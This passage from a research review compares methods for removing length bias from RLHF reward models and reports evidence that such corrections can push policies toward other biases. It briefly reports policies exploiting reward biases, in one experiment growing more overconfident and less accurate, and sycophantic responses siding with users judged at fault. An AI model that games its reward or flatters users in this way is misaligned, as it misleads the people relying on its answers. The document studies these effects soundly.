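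In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between ODIN's quality score and length was only −0.03. Its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Chen and colleagues then trained many policies with each reward model and compared those that wrote answers of similar length. Both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the ODIN policies, even though some of the competing policies had been trained with a length penalty.

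The near-zero correlation makes the correction look more complete than it was. The ODIN reward model was right on 82.4% of the pairs in which people chose the longer answer and 45.4% of those in which they chose the shorter one. The accuracy gap shrank only from 48 points to 37. Difficult pairs alone can't explain the 45.4%, since difficulty pulls accuracy towards 50%, not below it. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, and the reward model chose it in about 73%.

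The loss may be responsible, because it never compares the lengths of two answers to the same prompt. It measures the correlation between length and reward across answers to different prompts, and it treats chosen and rejected answers separately. If prompts that call for long answers get lower rewards overall, the correlation can be zero while the reward model still favours the longer answer to each prompt.

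Rewards can also depend on length when the correlation is zero, for example if they rise with length and then fall. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a curve to the relation. Its method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model that has learned a length bias. A small second network learns to predict the reward from the length of each answer alone. Training then alternates between the two networks every eight steps. The small network refits the curve, and the reward model learns to predict people's choices while reducing the correlation between its scores and the curve.

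The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A charge per token that suits short answers would therefore be too high for long ones. Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models on two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B:

| Reward model | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy gap, Qwen (points) | Accuracy, Gemma | Accuracy gap, Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
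| Ordinary | 70.1% | +23.8 | 66.4% | +33.2 |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | +20.8 | 67.3% | +27.6 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | +19.1 | 67.8% | +20.1 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | +7.9 | 67.3% | +2.7 |

FiMi-RM removed most of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. When each reward model picked the best of eight answers from the Qwen-based model, the length-controlled win rate was 72.6% with FiMi-RM and 68.3% with the ordinary reward model, and FiMi-RM's picks were about 15% shorter. Most of the answers used to fit the curve had fewer than 300 tokens, so its shape is weak evidence about the much longer answers that current models write. Zhao and colleagues also concede that people may really prefer detail, in which case a reward unrelated to length would be the wrong target.

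### Changing the training pairs

In the 700,000 preference pairs that Dong's team collected, the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to stop reward models from treating length as a sign of quality. They reason that an answer's quality depends on the prompt, while its length, bold text or stock opening stays the same whatever the prompt is. A reward model can't learn this difference from ordinary preference pairs, because both answers were written for the same prompt.

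Liu and colleagues therefore added pairs with answers borrowed from other prompts. If only one answer was written for the prompt, it wins, and if neither was, the pair is a tie. A long answer about gremolata that won its original comparison loses to an answer about tax when the question is about tax, so the length that helped predict the first verdict is misleading here. They mostly kept the added pairs that the original reward model had misjudged, which brought the total to 2.4 million pairs.

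Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The Chat Hard score rose by 14 points, while the Reasoning score fell by 4. A policy trained with the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, up from 33.5%, and its answers were 29% shorter. The win rate with ODIN in the same setup was 48.3%.

The method can also reduce biases that nobody has identified. Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen answers. In best-of-n sampling, the new reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to select answers with this opening.

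They also offer a proof that the added pairs remove the influence of such features, but it is less convincing than the results. Only the original pairs require a choice between two answers that both fit the prompt, and in those the longer answer still wins 60% of the time. A reward model could therefore learn to reject off-topic answers and then choose the longer of any two that remain. The trained policy's shorter answers suggest that the method worked better than that, at least in this case.

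In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) kept the prompt the same and varied the answers instead. They took 50,000 of the same pairs, all with a preferred answer that was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write variants of the answers. Some variants change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition, while others are the same length but have different content, for example because details were removed.

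They then checked whether a reward model reversed its preference when only the length changed. In 47% of the pairs, it reversed for more than half of the variants. The sample contained only the pairs most likely to show the bias, so 47% isn't the rate for ordinary pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores a long answer, A, above a short one, B, but scores B higher once A has been cut to B's length. Kim and colleagues add a training pair in which B is labelled better than the shortened A. They also add pairs in which A is labelled better than a version of the same length with worse content. One weakness is that the first label comes from the biased reward model's own scores at equal length, even though the original label favoured A. Another is that the preferred answer in both kinds of pair is an original and the rejected one is a GPT-4o-mini rewrite, so a reward model could learn to prefer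 unedited text.

On Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, retraining raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. The reward model stopped favoring the longer answer, but it did no better than guessing. Average accuracy on RewardBench was also near chance, at 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on the Arena test, so the test needs a matching set of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

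Surprisingly, a policy trained with this reward model did much better. Its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, against 19.0% with the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. The reward model may have learned something that RewardBench doesn't test, but an improved policy is weak evidence that a reward model can judge content, because Singhal and colleagues also got better answers from a reward that measured only length.

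In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the prompt could have almost no effect on reward models' verdicts. They replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt". One reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 57.9% of pairs with the real prompts and 58.2% without them. Across the six models tested, at least 88% of verdicts stayed the same.

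One remedy is to train the reward model to compare the same answer under two prompts. Suppose the chosen answer has 180 words. The reward model learns to score it higher under the original prompt than under the same prompt with a 100-word limit added. If the rejected answer has 120 words, the reward model learns to score it higher when the prompt also asks for 150 words or fewer, because the answer then satisfies an extra request. The answer is the same on both sides of each comparison, so a general preference for long answers can't help predict the winner.

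Both kinds of pair are necessary. With only the first kind, the prompt with a length limit is always ranked lower, so the reward model can learn that length limits are bad. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, most of the benefit disappeared.

In a test of the full method, GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, making the better answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. The Llama-based reward model was right on 72.4% of these pairs, compared with 60.9% for ODIN and 55.6% for the ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning with a Qwen-based reward model, the policy won 49% of comparisons with the model it had started from, up from 40% with the ordinary reward, and its answers were less than half as long.

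Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to an explicit understanding of length. A simpler explanation is that the new pairs train the reward model to use the prompt, since only the prompt differs within each pair. Pairs that add an instruction about something other than length, such as tone, would help show which explanation is right.

### Subtracting the reward expected at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores. They assume that each reward is the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus for a 900-character answer, they look at the rewards of many answers with about 900 characters, fit a short straight line through them, and give the nearest lengths the most weight. The corrected reward is

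$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \hat{r}(\ell)$$

where r̂(ℓ) is the fitted reward at length ℓ. Joining many short lines produces a curve, so the method can follow a bias that is steep for short answers and flat for long ones. It needs no labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Huang and colleagues applied this correction to 33 reward models. The average absolute correlation between reward and length on RewardBench fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, and the largest loss was about 1 point. A fixed length penalty reduced the correlation only to 0.21, partly because the same penalty is too large for some reward models and too small for others.

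The figure of 3.11 comes from a version that subtracts a length penalty before fitting the curve. In theory the penalty should make no difference, because a local linear fit absorbs any linear term, so it is unclear what the penalty contributed. The method also improved training without the penalty, with policies trained on the corrected rewards having length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on the original rewards.

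The method assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, it subtracts reward they deserve, as ArmoRM's subtraction of verbosity can. It also fits one curve to answers from many different prompts, which can create a length bias where there was none. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point each to two answers to a simple question, 100 and 200 words long, and 3 points each to two answers to a harder question, 500 and 600 words long. It shows no preference for length on either question. But a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.47 points per 100 words, and subtracting it puts the longer answer to each question 0.47 points behind the shorter one.

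### When people want a longer answer

Most of these methods aim for a reward that is unrelated to length on every prompt. Bu and colleagues object that this hurts on questions where people want detail. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head, like ODIN's, but keeps both. A third head, g, reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + g(x)\, r_L(x, y)$$

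Ideally, g is large when a question needs a full answer and close to zero when it doesn't. The table shows the results on WebGPT. "Balanced pairs" means an ordinary reward model trained on length-balanced data, an approach Singhal and colleagues had tried earlier.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | When people chose the longer answer | When people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
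| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| Bu and colleagues | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

ODIN overcorrected here, with an accuracy gap of −6 points, but undercorrected on the dataset Chen and colleagues used, where it left a gap of +37 points.

GPT-4o also compared the policy trained with each corrected reward model against the policy trained with the ordinary one. Bu and colleagues' policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and the policy trained with balanced pairs won 25% and lost 45%. The balanced-pairs policy wrote by far the shortest answers, and the ordinary policy wrote the longest. A judge's preference for length could explain some of the differences among the three corrected policies, but not why Bu and colleagues' policy beat the ordinary one.

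The gain in accuracy was less consistent. In tests on two other datasets and with two other base models, the method always beat ODIN and balancing, but it beat the ordinary reward model only once and trailed it by 0.3 to 1.7 points in the other three cases.

The results show that length predicts people's choices better on some prompts than on others, but not that people wanted the extra length. If annotators overrate long answers mainly on certain topics, the third head will learn to reproduce that mistake, and accuracy will rise. A better test would be to ask people how long an answer they want before they see any. The formula also weights length without setting a point at which an answer is long enough. Wherever g is positive, the length head keeps adding reward as the answer grows, so a policy can get more reward by writing 600 words where 300 would do.

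### How a correction can create another bias

Even a correction of the right size may have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, argues that when developers remove one bias from a reward, training can push the policy towards a different one. For example, a policy might answer, "It was probably Canberra, although I'm not certain." Under a length penalty, the words that express doubt are the easiest to cut. Many reward models also score confident answers higher, so "It was Canberra" earns more reward both for being shorter and for sounding more confident.

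The optimal policy under the usual training objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

Training starts from the probabilities of the starting model, π_ref, and raises those of high-reward answers. A simplified case shows what this does to two related features. Suppose that length and confidence follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. If the reward gives weight a to length and c to confidence, training changes their averages by

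$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{a + \rho c}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{c + \rho a}{\beta}$$

Let β be 1, a be 0.5 and c be 0.3. If longer answers contain more hedging, ρ is negative, say −0.6. Before any correction, answers get longer by 0.32 standard deviations and confidence doesn't change, because the rewards for length and confidence have equal and opposite effects on it. If a developer removes the reward for length by setting a to 0, answers get shorter by 0.18 standard deviations, as the developer might have hoped, but confidence rises by 0.30 because the reward for length no longer offsets the reward for confidence.

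The same correction could be harmless with another starting model. If ρ is zero, confidence rises by 0.30 with or without the correction. If ρ is +0.6, the correction reduces the rise in confidence from 0.60 to 0.30.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a correction by how it affects the true quality of the policy's answers and whether it changes some other irrelevant feature.

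| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell success from substitution or overcorrection. The argument goes as follows:

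1. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as those in RewardBench. Any score from such a test depends only on those answers, their rewards and their features.
2. The trained policy depends on something else as well, namely the model it started from.
3. One can therefore keep the test answers, the reward model, the correction and the true quality of every answer the same, and change only the starting model.
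4. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which the same correction leads to success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection.
5. Every score on the fixed answers is identical in all four cases, so no such score can distinguish them. This holds even if the test knows the true quality of each answer.

A second theorem states that we can tell these results apart by measuring true quality and the irrelevant features in answers from policies trained before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and nobody can measure true quality exactly. The first theorem is more informative, but it shows only that a fixed test can be misleading, not how often it is. In practice, reward models that do better on RewardBench may still tend to train better policies, but the link isn't reliable. The paper cites a study in which the reward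 model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy.

A correlation of zero on one set of answers doesn't guarantee zero on another, because the correlation depends on the answers as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model's length bonus rises steadily to 1 point at 100 tokens and then stays flat, roughly the shape that Zhao and colleagues found. A developer measures the bias on answers of up to 100 tokens and subtracts 1 point per 100 tokens, which brings the correlation on those answers to zero. If the policy then writes answers of 200 to 300 tokens, they all get the same bonus, but the correction lowers the score of a 300-token answer by 1 point more than that of a 200-token answer.

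Lamparth and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind when they retested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues on five reward models, including the Skywork and AllenAI models described earlier. On AlpacaEval answers, the method reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n sampling compares, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before calibration. On GSM8K maths problems, all five models ended up with positive correlations, which were larger than before for the four newer models.

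The correction also changed which answers the reward models picked as the best of several. The length-controlled win rate of the picked answers fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others. In maths, one reward model's accuracy dropped by 3.6 points. None of these changes showed up in the pooled correlation. Fitting the curve separately for each prompt might avoid part of the problem, but it would need many answers per prompt.

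### Shorter answers, more confidence, fewer correct facts

To test whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting.

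| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The policy became somewhat more confident and much less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have seen shorter answers and no loss of accuracy. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

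It is less clear that a shift towards confidence caused the damage. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. A small model that writes less may instead have less room to recall and check facts before it answers. Penalising overconfidence as well as length would help to separate the two explanations, because accuracy should recover if the pressure towards confidence was the cause.

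The penalty was also severe. Even the weaker version was about ten times as large as the one Dong and colleagues used, which comes to about 0.4 points per 100 tokens, although the two reward models may use different scales. Skywork-Llama-8B also had little verbosity bias to correct, and it already gave long maths solutions lower scores. So the experiment is better evidence about the effects of an excessive length penalty than about corrections that remove only a real bias.

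Pressure to be brief could also make a policy more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear, because agreeing takes fewer words than explaining what someone did wrong. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault, and the responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

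### Testing for side effects

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another, though this doesn't mean the corrections failed. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, but for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to show whether a new bias had appeared. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers before and after the correction.

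They recommend testing the corrected reward with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, using at least two starting models from different families, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. Developers should also report the spread of rewards before and after the correction. The optimal policy depends on r/β, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty for distance from the starting model, so halving every difference in reward has the same effect as doubling β. A benchmark that checks only rankings will miss this change because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

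Even these tests cover only the features someone thought to measure. A policy could pass tests for length, confidence and sycophancy and still have learned to use more bold text.
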